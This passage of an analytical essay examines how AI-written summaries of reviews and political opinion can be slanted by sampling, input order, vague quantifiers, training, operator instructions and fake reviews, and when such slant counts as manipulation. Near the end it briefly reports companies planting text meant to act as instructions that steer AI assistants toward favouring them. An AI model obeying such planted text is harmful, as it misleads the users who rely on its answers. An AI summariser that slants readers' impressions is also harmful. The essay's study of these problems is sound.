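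The other definition was based on the meaning of the opinions rather than on what the writers believed about themselves. A program turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar opinions lay close together. It then grouped opinions on tariffs by stance and those on AI by topic, and picked out the ones furthest from their neighbours within each group. For tariffs, these were the most isolated tenth. One of them was that tariffs were good because they restarted public conversations about race. The gap in representation was about 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Across all ten original questions it averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers chose the "minority" at random.

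The two definitions picked out largely different people. Of those whom either method placed in the minority, fewer than 10 per cent were in both groups. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something ordinary, such as that they were unsure about tariffs. People with unusual arguments often didn't realise their arguments were unusual.

These gaps are consistent but modest. On the human judges' five-point scale, 0.036 is equivalent to about 0.3 of a point and 0.08 to about 0.6. Neither definition of a minority measures the smaller side of a divided public, the minority that matters most for a reversed majority. The program looked for unusual reasoning within each side, so its outliers included people on the larger side, and the people who felt outnumbered may have been wrong about that. The study shows that summaries tend to omit unusual opinions, which is unfair under the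 equal-coverage standard but may be acceptable under the prevalence standard.

Giving the model more opinions did not solve the problem. Average scores rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to 300, the largest number tested. An operator who summarises every review instead of a sample removes one source of slant, but the model can still omit much of the input.

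### The order of the input

Language models don't always use all parts of their input equally, and some make less use of the middle of a long text. The order of the source texts could therefore affect whose opinions reach the summary. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested this with 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. The summaries showed a slight bias towards whichever article came first. They were closer to it in meaning by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect.

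Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found much larger effects. They had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches in total. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. The researchers scored each reconstruction by comparing it with the original speech, so a speaker the summary ignored would score zero.

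Their statistical model for Claude Sonnet 4 implies a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker in a debate, 0.17 for someone in the middle and 0.22 for the last. GPT-5's scores were much more even, at about 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the end of the debate and left out many middle speakers. An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly change this pattern.

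Dividing the work into stages helped. The model first made structured notes on each speech separately, then combined the notes by type (issues, positions, arguments and proposals), and finally wrote the summary. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the implied score of a middle speaker from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38.

The DeliberationBank researchers found no such effect with short comments. Their paper's introduction lists order bias among the weaknesses it identifies, but its appendix reports that a comment's position had no consistent relation to how well the summary represented it. They tested GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model with up to 1,000 comments as input. The results may differ because the material did. A speech in a debate may make points that nobody else makes, and Cunningham and colleagues scored whether the summary credited them to the right speaker.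 Among 1,000 comments, the same opinion occurs at many positions, so a model that skips the middle will probably find it elsewhere.

That protection would disappear if the operator sorted the input by opinion. If a shop feeds in its five-star reviews first, a model that gives more weight to early text will give more weight to praise. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which arranging tweets by dialect made summaries favour whichever group came first. An operator could therefore slant a summary by reordering the input, but only if the model is sensitive to order. GPT-5's results suggest that some models are much less sensitive than others.

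### "Some", "many" and "most"

After these steps, a summary must still describe how common each remaining opinion is. Older summarisers often did this inaccurately. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov, 2021) reports that its system had trouble using phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers" accurately, and tended to base them on the words it had just written instead of on the reviews. Such phrases may therefore not reflect how many reviewers held an opinion.

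Later models also use these words differently from people. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. They asked, in six languages, whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" best described the share of squares. People's use of "most" peaked when they judged the share to be 91 to 100 per cent, while the models' use peaked for shares between 51 and 70 per cent. In one comparison, the middle half of uses of "many" fell between 40 and 80 per cent for people and between 30 and 50 per cent for the reasoning models.

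If models write about reviews in the same way, readers may overestimate how common an opinion is. A model might write that "many" customers had trouble with a kettle's lid when 35 per cent did, and a shopper might take that to mean well over half. In the street example, this error would add to the sampling error. The sampler turns 40 per cent support into 57 per cent, the model calls that "most", and a reader could imagine that almost everyone agrees.

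Still, counting shapes in a picture is a different task from summarising reviews, and newer models may be closer to human usage. The experiment also offered no stronger option such as "nearly all", which probably made people more likely to choose "most" for the highest shares. It tested which words people choose but not what they infer from them. Prompts that make a model estimate how common each opinion is before it writes can help, as a later section explains.

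"Some" is even less precise. In logic it is compatible with "all", but readers often take it to mean "some but not all". If 60 per cent of customers make a complaint, it is true that "some" customers made it, but many readers of a summary worded that way will assume that the complaint is uncommon.

### Summaries of political opinion

Political text raises the possibility that a model favours one side whatever its place in the input. An early test came from Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*. They studied nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, language models that are now of mainly historical interest. Each summarised sets of 20 American political tweets, in which the left-leaning share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A classifier then labelled each sentence of the summary as left- or right-leaning. Because every tweet and every sentence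 had to be one or the other, the bias score that Huang and colleagues used reduces to a subtraction:

bias = left-leaning share of the tweets − left-leaning share of the summary

A negative score means the summary leaned further left than the tweets. When 75 per cent of the tweets were right-leaning and the rest left-leaning, all nine models had negative scores before any further training, ranging from −0.20 to −0.35. Five scored below −0.25, which means left-leaning sentences made up more than half of their average summary. When 75 per cent of the tweets were left-leaning, left-leaning sentences were still the majority in every model's average summary.

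Training could make the bias much worse or reduce it, depending on the method. Given right-leaning input, in which 25 per cent of the tweets were left-leaning, untrained BART Base wrote summaries that were 48 per cent left-leaning. Standard training on a set of tweet summaries raised that figure to 71 per cent, while a lighter method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters lowered it to 36 per cent. Two operators could therefore train the same model on the same examples and report opposite majorities, without either of them having considered politics.

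The classifier labelled about 92 per cent of tweets correctly, but it had no neutral label, so it had to assign every vague sentence to a side. Untrained models often write vague text, so this may account for some of the apparent bias.

Cunningham and colleagues found a bias in a similar direction in much newer models. Once the researchers allowed for speaking order, summaries by the Claude models contained more of what left-of-centre members of the European Parliament had said. This was mainly because the summaries left out more of what other members had said, rather than because they distorted it. With Phi-4, the researchers could see the political difference only after they had reduced the effect of speaking order, because the basic summaries ignored too many speakers from every party.

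The study used speeches that named politicians gave in 2005 and 2006, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries of public comments. Parties also differ in which languages their members speak, and the summaries represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully. Still, omission would be the hardest kind of bias for a reader to notice, since every sentence in such a summary can be accurate.

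Standard automatic checks can also miss the omission of a speaker. Cunningham and colleagues made up a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks this a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that left Ringo out scored higher (0.71) than an accurate paraphrase of all three (0.62), so a developer who relied on that measure would choose the summary without him.

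### Accident and intention

These slants may all be accidental. No study described here found an operator weighting a sample or sorting reviews to mislead anyone, and Huang and colleagues say explicitly that they are not suggesting language models are intentionally biased. Some accidental slants may not benefit anyone, since it is hard to see who would gain from neglecting the middle speakers in a debate.

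The objection is right about intention, but the premise concerns only what a summary can do. Accidents are good evidence of that, because an operator can often produce on purpose what a careless design produces by mistake. For example, an operator could give favourable posts double weight with a small change to the sampling program. The language model would not need to follow a biased instruction, because it would never receive the posts that the program left out. Later sections discuss how fake reviews can have a similar effect by changing the pool, and how models can alter the framing of the reviews they receive.

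Unintentional bias makes deliberate slanting harder to prove. If ordinary summaries already lean towards positive or left-leaning opinions, an operator accused of favouring those opinions can say the model caused the lean, and this may be true.

Readers also cannot tell from a summary's text whether the sample behind it was fair. "Most people support the plan" reads the same whether it comes from a fair sample of a city where 57 per cent are in favour or a weighted sample of one where 40 per cent are. An outsider needs the full pool of posts to tell the two apart, and the sample as well to find out whether an error arose in the sampling or the writing. Liu and Zhang could separate Weibo's sampling from its writing only because they could collect both the full pool and the sample.

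## When a slanted summary counts as manipulation

An outsider who has all the reviews can show that a summary is slanted, but not that anyone has manipulated its readers. The gentler kettle summary began with praise for the fast boiling and the colour and ended with "Some mention problems with the lid", although 70 of the 200 reviewers had reported a broken lid. The slant could have come about in several ways.

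If the summariser undercounted the lid complaints only once, the summary contains an error, and the next error could just as easily exaggerate complaints. If the summariser plays down complaints about kettle after kettle, it has a bias, whatever the cause. Someone who mentioned the lid only briefly because the manufacturer had since replaced it would be editing, which means leaving things out to give readers what is useful to them. The same sentences in the manufacturer's own brochure would be advocacy, since people expect a manufacturer to make the best case for its product.

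Philosophers often use "persuasion" in a narrow sense, to mean changing someone's mind by giving them reasons they can weigh. Fast boiling is a real reason to buy a kettle, so the summary is partly persuasion in this sense. It becomes deception if someone knowingly uses it to give shoppers a false belief, such as that hardly anyone had trouble with the lid.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but describes deep disagreement about what examples such as guilt trips, flattery and misleading emphasis have in common. Coercion is hardly at issue here, because a slanted summary of kettle reviews, for example, leaves a shopper free to buy any kettle.

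A selective summary can be manipulative even though every summary has to leave something out. An operator who omits opinions about a kettle's lid to sell more kettles can't excuse this by saying that some omission was unavoidable. Defenders of "nudges", subtle design choices that steer people without restricting them, sometimes make the same kind of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with the example of a crowded subway train on which passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. One passenger, on the way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door. That passenger isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

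### How true sentences mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can convey more than they state. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires, and they work out what the speaker must mean if that is so. Grice called this implied meaning a conversational implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, although the teacher doesn't state it.

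A shopper can reason about the kettle in the same way. The page presents the text as a summary of what customers think. A summariser that had found broken lids in more than a third of the reviews would surely have made that clear, because it matters to anyone buying a kettle. The text mentions only "some" problems, so the shopper concludes that such problems are uncommon. Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion is false because it relies on the mistaken assumption that the summary is representative.

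Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding something that rules it out, as in "Some mention problems with the lid, in fact more than a third". The heading "Our favourite comments" also does this, whereas "What customers think" makes the implicature stronger. What readers infer from an omission also depends on the standard they think the summariser follows. Tripadvisor told Which? that it reports only the most frequent points. Readers who knew this would have less reason to feel reassured when a summary doesn't mention a rare danger.

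A closely related practice is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passively failing to disclose something. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. A seller whose car has twice failed to start could palter by replying that it drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. An operator that deliberately slants a summary is usually paltering too, because it publishes true praise where shoppers look for an overall verdict.

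In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer whom the researchers had trained. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. When the seller asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
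|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between paltering (misleading with true statements) and lying were not statistically significant. After learning the truth, the sellers also rated palterers about as dishonest as liars. The study was small, and its sellers could rely only on what the buyer told them, whereas a shopper can read the reviews behind a summary. The study shows that true statements can mislead about as well as false ones, but it doesn't show how often summaries mislead people.

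People also seem to find paltering easier to justify. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling the unreliable car, with a one-dollar bonus if it sold. Honesty gave them a 30 per cent chance of a sale. Some could lie instead, which raised the chance to 80 per cent, and 55 per cent of them did. Others could palter instead, and 71 per cent of them did, although it raised the chance only to 60 per cent. Staff who would refuse to publish a false summary might therefore accept a misleading one made of true sentences.

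One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors state that Gino did not help collect the data for either of this paper's experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean that the target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. The shopper in the kettle example knows that a summary may affect the decision, but doesn't know that the shop has told its summariser to favour praise. Whether the shopper could easily find out depends partly on the number of reviews. A patient person could check 10 reviews, but hardly anyone would check 20,000.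 The same instruction might therefore count as manipulation for a kettle with thousands of reviews but not for one with only a few.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target recognizes it. Klenk also objects that, on this view, a target who uncovers the influence has not been manipulated. If two shoppers read the kettle summary and only one notices the slant, the shop has manipulated only the other, although it treated them identically. Klenk worries that this view shifts responsibility to the targets and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. A defender could reply that the shop tried to manipulate both shoppers and succeeded with one, just as a liar deceives only those who believe the lie. That seems to answer the objection about the shoppers,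 but it doesn't explain how a guilt trip can be manipulative when its target recognizes it.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives a different account, in which manipulation is a kind of trickery. To manipulate people is to try to lead their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and that people should attend to the beliefs relevant to their decision. Deliberate omission can therefore be manipulative. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that fails to mention how much of its donations goes on overheads. The kettle summary could also be manipulative, since it gives about as much attention to the colour, which 25 reviewers liked, as to the lid.

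Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by what the influencer believes would be ideal for the target. Under this standard, if the shop's manager sincerely but wrongly believed that a new design had made the lid complaints irrelevant, playing them down would not be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Under that standard, the manager's sincerity would be no defence.

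Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. This definition fits the kettle example better than the common description of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. The common description doesn't fit because the shopper reasons perfectly well from misleading evidence.

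Suppose a shop has a language model write 20 summaries of the kettle's reviews, shows each to a different group of shoppers and keeps the one that sells the most kettles. Even if that summary is accurate, the shop is acting manipulatively on Klenk's account, because it would have kept the summary just as readily if it had been misleading. This makes manipulation a very wide category, which probably includes much ordinary advertising. Klenk does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition, and acknowledges in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) that avoiding an overly broad category remains a challenge.

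### Five cases

None of these philosophers was writing about opinion summaries, but their accounts can be applied to them. The table gives the verdict each account seems to imply.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery (Noggle) | Disregard for reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is too positive and the operator doesn't know | No, if someone must have meant to hide the influence | No | Only if the operator chose the model to influence readers and ignored whether it informed them |
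| An operator discovers the slant and keeps it because it sells | Yes | Yes, if it is relying on readers being misled | Yes |
| A shop tells its summariser to stress praise | Yes | Yes, unless the shop sincerely thinks this gives buyers a truer picture | Yes, unless the shop chose this to inform buyers |
| A campaign labels a summary as its own selection | No | No, unless it uses points it thinks false or irrelevant | Possibly |
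| An operator softens abuse to calm a discussion | Yes, unless it tells readers | Depends on what it wants readers to believe | Yes, if it cares only about the calming effect |

The positive summaries that Liu and Zhang found on Weibo would be accidental positivity if nobody at the company wanted them. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) use intent to separate AI systems that manipulate incidentally, for example by chance, from those with a systematic pattern of manipulation aimed at some outcome. Accidental positivity falls between the two because it is systematic but not aimed at any outcome.

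How the operator trained the model also matters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. A summariser trained to increase sales may have an incentive to describe products too favourably, while one trained to match careful human summaries has no such incentive unless those summaries are also too favourable. An incentive doesn't prove that the system responds to it, but it makes the claim that a slant is accidental less convincing.

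An operator may keep a summariser that it knows is slanted without wanting readers to be misled. A useful test is whether it would still want the summariser if every reader corrected for the slant. If it keeps the summariser for extra sales that would then disappear, it is relying on readers being misled, which looks very much like an intention to lead them astray. If it keeps the summariser only because a replacement would be expensive, the false impression is a side effect that it tolerates. That may be irresponsible, but it is not trickery in Noggle's sense.

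A shop that stresses praise when it summarizes reviews of its kettle might say that it sincerely thinks the kettle is good and the complaints are exaggerated. That would defend what it wants shoppers to believe about the kettle, but the shop can still be knowingly giving them a false idea of what the reviewers wrote.

Of the 1,000 people who posted about closing a street to cars, 400 were in favour. If a campaign for the closure publishes a summary headed "Supporters' comments, chosen by us", readers who see the heading have no good reason to infer that most people agree, so the summary is ordinary advocacy.

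On Klenk's account, however, open influence can still be manipulative. Klenk describes a marketing expert who starts to see adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands exactly why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to plan for children. A campaign could likewise choose the comments that move readers most, without caring whether they contain a good reason. But if it chooses comments because they explain the case for closing the street, it is informing readers about one side of the argument, which seems closer to persuasion.

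Suppose an opponent of the closure writes that the council is run by idiots who never think about disabled drivers. The summary "Opponents say the plan ignores disabled drivers" removes the insult but keeps the reason. The summary "Some residents have questions about access" also removes the opposition. Noggle would not call it manipulative to calm readers whose anger the operator sincerely thinks excessive, but it would be manipulative to make them believe that opponents are milder than the operator knows them to be.

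A good motive doesn't fully excuse manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone manipulates a friend into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. This may be right on balance, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better. An operator that wants a calmer discussion can usually avoid manipulation by leaving out the insults, reporting the strength of the opposition accurately and telling readers what it has done.

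### Can an operator manipulate without meaning to?

The best argument for requiring intent is the comparison with lying. People who sincerely say that the Earth is flat are wrong, but they aren't lying. Noggle argues that manipulation should work in the same way, because otherwise people could manipulate others without being able to tell, and it makes little sense to prohibit what people cannot recognise in their own conduct. Intent also separates actions that look alike, such as describing a famine vividly, which may be honest moral persuasion or a cynical attempt to exploit sympathy. An operator that tries to write fair summaries and fails has done something different from a shop that orders unfair ones, and we can already call the operator's failure "biased" or "careless" without calling it manipulation.

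The best argument against requiring intent is that it rewards companies for not checking what they publish. In the experiment with 20 summaries, perhaps nobody reads them, and software publishes whichever one sells the most. If that version hides the broken lids, it misleads shoppers as much as if a manager had written it. Klenk therefore asks what function a design serves. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers from leaving, even if no employee intended that.

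Some philosophers think even individuals can manipulate without intending to mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to try to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent could deny that she is manipulative.

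Negligence and indifference are easy to confuse. Klenk calls manipulation "negligent influence" in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, but later stopped using the word "carelessness" because it suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers. An operator that checks its summaries with a badly designed test may be negligent in the ordinary sense, but it isn't indifferent, because it is trying to inform readers. Some looser views would still count its summariser as manipulative. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could look at whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence, where it is hard to show that an AI system intends to manipulate.

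The argument that manipulation requires intent is strong for the operator with a bad test, but weaker for the one that publishes whatever sells. The latter deliberately set up a process that rewards misleading summaries whenever they sell better, and it could easily have foreseen that effect. It seems reasonable to call its conduct manipulative, and to call the operator with the bad test negligent.

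The two sides would also look for different evidence. Anyone trying to prove intent needs to know what people inside the company believed and wanted. Noggle accepts that this is usually very difficult, and suggests encouraging people to examine their own motives instead of relying on blame or punishment, which is little help against a company. Indifference should be easier to investigate, because a company may keep records of what it tested. Investigators could ask whether anyone compared the summaries with the reviews, and whether the shop ever rejected a summary for being misleading even though it increased sales. Consumer law can sometimes make it unnecessary to prove intent, because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead, as a later section explains.

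## Who can slant a summary: operators, contributors and model developers

Anyone investigating a slanted summary has to work out who could have caused the slant. In the kettle example, the operator is the shop. Contributors are the people who write the reviews, some of whom may work for the kettle's manufacturer. The developer of the language model probably knows nothing about the kettle, but its training decisions affect every summary the model writes. One company can have several of these roles. Amazon, for instance, runs a summariser and also sells some of the products its customers review.

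The argument's second premise is that someone has both the means and a motive to slant summaries. This is a weaker claim than that someone has already done so, and the evidence for the two claims is very different.

### Operators

An operator can choose the sample, the order of the input and the model, but its instructions to the model are probably the easiest thing to change. The clearest evidence of what one instruction can do comes from X, formerly Twitter. Its "Explain this post" feature uses Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, to give background on a post in a few bullet points. This is only indirect evidence about opinion summaries, because the feature explains single posts rather than reporting what many people think. But X has published the instructions it gives Grok, so outsiders can test them.

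For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) collected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. They sent every post to Grok five times with X's instructions. Each reply contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. A claim that only reported a fact could count as taking a side. In the examples that the researchers gave GPT-5.4 as a guide, a statistic suggesting that abortion is safer than childbirth counted as pro-choice.

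Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of the claims took its side and 10 per cent took the opposite side. When the post was pro-life, more than half took its side and only 4 per cent opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this imbalance with two differences in probability:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

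opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

Grok favoured the pro-life side mainly by backing up its posts, and much less by contradicting the other side's. The estimated support bias was 0.24 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.38), and the estimated opposition bias was 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08). Both would be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike.

X's instructions included four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. Only the guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" significantly increased both biases. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) It raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

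The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it ends with an instruction for Grok to remain objective. A manager who approved it might not have known which side of the abortion debate it would help. The audit therefore doesn't establish what X intended. The company may have wanted more conservative answers, or just less conventional ones.

The audit has other limits. The researchers used xAI's interface for software developers instead of the X app, so users of the app may have seen different replies. They tested posts from 2016 on a single topic and relied on a language model to judge the claims. Still, the result shows that an operator can change the balance of what readers see with one harmless-looking sentence. An operator could also test several such sentences and keep the one whose side effects it liked.

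Operators have reasons both to slant summaries and to keep them fair. A shop that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to make all its summaries a little too kind, but much less reason to favour one kettle over another unless it earns more from that kettle. If a customer buys a kettle because of a flattering summary and the lid breaks, the shop may have to deal with a return and an annoyed customer. A social network might want to calm arguments or please a government, and its owner might have political preferences, but users who notice a slant may leave.

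Some operators deliberately choose one-sided summaries. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a set of slides, describes a field experiment on review summaries for cars costing about $62,000 on average. Some shoppers saw summaries of both praise and criticism, and others saw "positive only" summaries. The slides name CarMax, an American used-car dealer, as a real example of the positive-only kind. Whether such a summary misleads readers depends largely on its heading. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) applies the phrase in its title to positivity bias in AI review summaries, though such bias can also be accidental.

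### Sellers and fake reviews

Contributors can't change the summariser, but they can supply more of the kind of content it selects. A seller has a stronger motive to do this than the shop, because the seller loses the sale if the customer buys a different kettle. Sellers also have a long record of manipulating reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes how sellers use platforms such as Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. In September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator alleged that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with fake reviews, some written by AI and others by paid reviewers on Telegram (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026).

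When Amazon launched its summaries in August 2023, the marketing professor Brett Hollenbeck predicted that sellers would immediately try to manipulate them (Marketplace, *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions*, 2023). Amazon said that machine learning models would keep fake reviews out of the summaries. O'Sullivan (2023), in *Amazon’s New AI Tool Will Change the Way We Read Reviews*, doubted this would be enough, given that Amazon had blocked 200 million fake reviews in 2022.

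Some fake reviews get past the filters, and Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in a working paper, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, that they affect a summary more than they affect the average star rating. In their description, Amazon's system first finds keywords that many reviews mention, such as "quality". It then classifies each mention as positive or negative and works out the overall sentiment for each keyword. Finally, a small language model writes the paragraph. Every review counts equally towards an average star rating, but a review that mentions none of the keywords has no influence on the summary's sentiment.

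Fake reviews are more likely to mention the keywords, for two reasons. Paid reviewers mostly praise general merits that would suit almost any product, while real customers describe their own experiences, which vary a lot. Fake reviews also tend to be longer, so each covers more of these general themes. A program that looks for common themes therefore finds the ones that fake reviews share.

Suppose a kettle has 80 genuine reviews and 20 fake ones. Each genuine review discusses one of 20 themes, and each theme gets four genuine mentions, two positive and two negative. Each fake review praises two of the same four general themes, such as quality and value, which adds ten positive mentions to each of the four. Those four themes now have 14 mentions each and become the keywords, while every other theme has only four. Fake reviews supply 40 of the 56 keyword mentions, so 86 per cent of keyword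 mentions are positive, although only 60 per cent of the reviews are.

Zhai and Ching define over-representation by comparing how likely fake and authentic reviews are to enter the sentiment analysis. If K means that a review mentions at least one keyword, a summary over-represents fake reviews when:

P(K | fake) > P(K | authentic)

In the invented example, these probabilities are 100 per cent and 20 per cent. The real difference seems to be much smaller. Zhai and Ching tested an archive of older Amazon reviews. Earlier researchers had identified sellers that bought reviews and people who wrote them. Zhai and Ching counted a review as fake if it gave five stars and one of these people wrote it about one of these sellers' products. They used a standard program to group reviews with common themes. It placed 50 per cent of the fake reviews in a group, compared with 42 per cent of the authentic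 ones and 44 per cent of the authentic five-star ones. At those rates, if 20 per cent of a product's reviews were fake, about 23 per cent of the reviews that mentioned a common theme would be fake.

Zhai and Ching also studied Amazon's own keywords and summaries for 16,921 products, which they collected in September 2025. They couldn't tell which of the current reviews were fake, so they used two proxies. Products that Amazon itself sells represented those with few fake reviews, because earlier research had found that Amazon rarely manipulates reviews. To represent products with many fake reviews, they used those with a grade of C or lower from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews. For each group they calculated:

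coverage ratio = (number of keywords × average number of reviews mentioning each) / total number of reviews

This ratio is the average number of keyword mentions per review. Zhai and Ching describe it as the share of reviews that the summary represents, but a review that mentions two keywords counts twice. The table shows their results.

| Measure | Products sold by Amazon, compared with all others | Products with low RateBud grades, compared with others not sold by Amazon |
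|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | 0.33, against 0.45 | 0.75, against 0.44 |
| Average sentiment of keywords, from −1 to 1 | 0.04 lower | 0.04 higher |
| Tone of the summary paragraph, in stars | 0.07 lower | 0.10 higher |

The researchers measured a paragraph's tone by asking a language model how good a shopper would think the product was, on Amazon's star scale. Both sentiment comparisons were between products on the same page of search results and adjusted for the products' ratings and categories. The summaries of products with suspicious reviews were therefore more positive than the products' ratings would suggest, but only by about a tenth of a star.

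These results are also some evidence that Amazon, as an operator, wasn't using summaries to promote its own stock over other sellers' products, since the summaries for its own products were slightly less flattering. This doesn't rule out other motives for slanting summaries, because Amazon also earns money when other sellers' products sell.

The gap between Amazon's products and other sellers' disappeared when Zhai and Ching looked only at products costing more than $100. Sellers usually refund the price to people who write fake reviews, so faking reviews of expensive products costs sellers more. The result is therefore consistent with fake reviews causing the gap. But cheap products may differ in other ways. For example, there may be less to say about them.

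Zhai and Ching compared sales ranks before and after Amazon introduced the summaries. Relative to other products, those with low RateBud grades rose by around 20 per cent in the rankings, and those sold by Amazon fell by around 10 per cent. Trends had not differed significantly beforehand. Sales ranks only compare products with one another, so these figures don't measure how many extra items anyone sold.

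The proxies limit what these findings can prove. Amazon decides which products to sell, so its products may differ from others in ways that the controls missed. RateBud's grades depend partly on the text of the reviews, so similar reviews might themselves lower a product's grade, which could explain why low-graded products have many reviews on the same themes. About 70 per cent of the low-graded products had a C, which Zhai and Ching call ambiguous, although the results were largely consistent when they left those products out.

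The result for sales ranks also has a possible explanation other than fake reviews raising sales. RateBud's grades date from 2025, after the sales data (2022 to 2024), and depend partly on how quickly reviews arrive. A product that happened to become popular after August 2023 would have gained reviews quickly, which could have lowered its grade.

The study provides good evidence that Amazon's summaries are more favorable to products with suspicious reviews. It provides weaker evidence that fake reviews are the cause, and still weaker evidence that the summaries increased those products' sales. It doesn't show that sellers were trying to influence the summaries. Sellers were buying fake reviews before the summaries existed, and *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) treats this as a way of misinforming shoppers, whether or not there is a summary. The influence of fake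 reviews on summaries may so far be mostly a side effect.

AI could strengthen or weaken this effect. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) points out that AI makes fake reviews much cheaper to produce, and that AI-written fakes may be more varied than older ones. More varied reviews would share fewer themes, so each would probably influence the summary less. But a seller could afford many more of them.

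### Coordinated posts and planted text

Repetition can have a similar effect in a political discussion. In the street closure example, 400 people posted in favour and 600 against. Suppose a campaign group encouraged supporters to mention cleaner air and all 400 did so, while the opponents gave ten different reasons, each given by 60 people. A summariser that ranks reasons by how often they appear will put cleaner air first by a wide margin, although most people oppose the plan. Fake accounts could widen the margin further.

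Coordination is not always dishonest. The 400 supporters may all sincerely care about clean air, just as people who sign a petition usually agree with it. This makes it hard for an operator to defend against repetition. Counting near-identical posts only once reduces the influence of fake accounts, but it also undercounts real people who agree with one another. Zhai and Ching's results concern shopping, so they are only indirect evidence of how much repetition matters in politics.

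Some businesses try to influence the AI system directly by planting text that it may treat as an instruction. In a 60-day review, Microsoft (2026) found 50 examples from 31 companies trying to make AI assistants favour them in later answers. These attempts targeted personal assistants, not opinion summarisers, and Microsoft says their effectiveness varied. They show that ordinary companies, not only criminals, are willing to try this, and a seller would have much the same motive to influence a summary of its reviews.

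### Model developers

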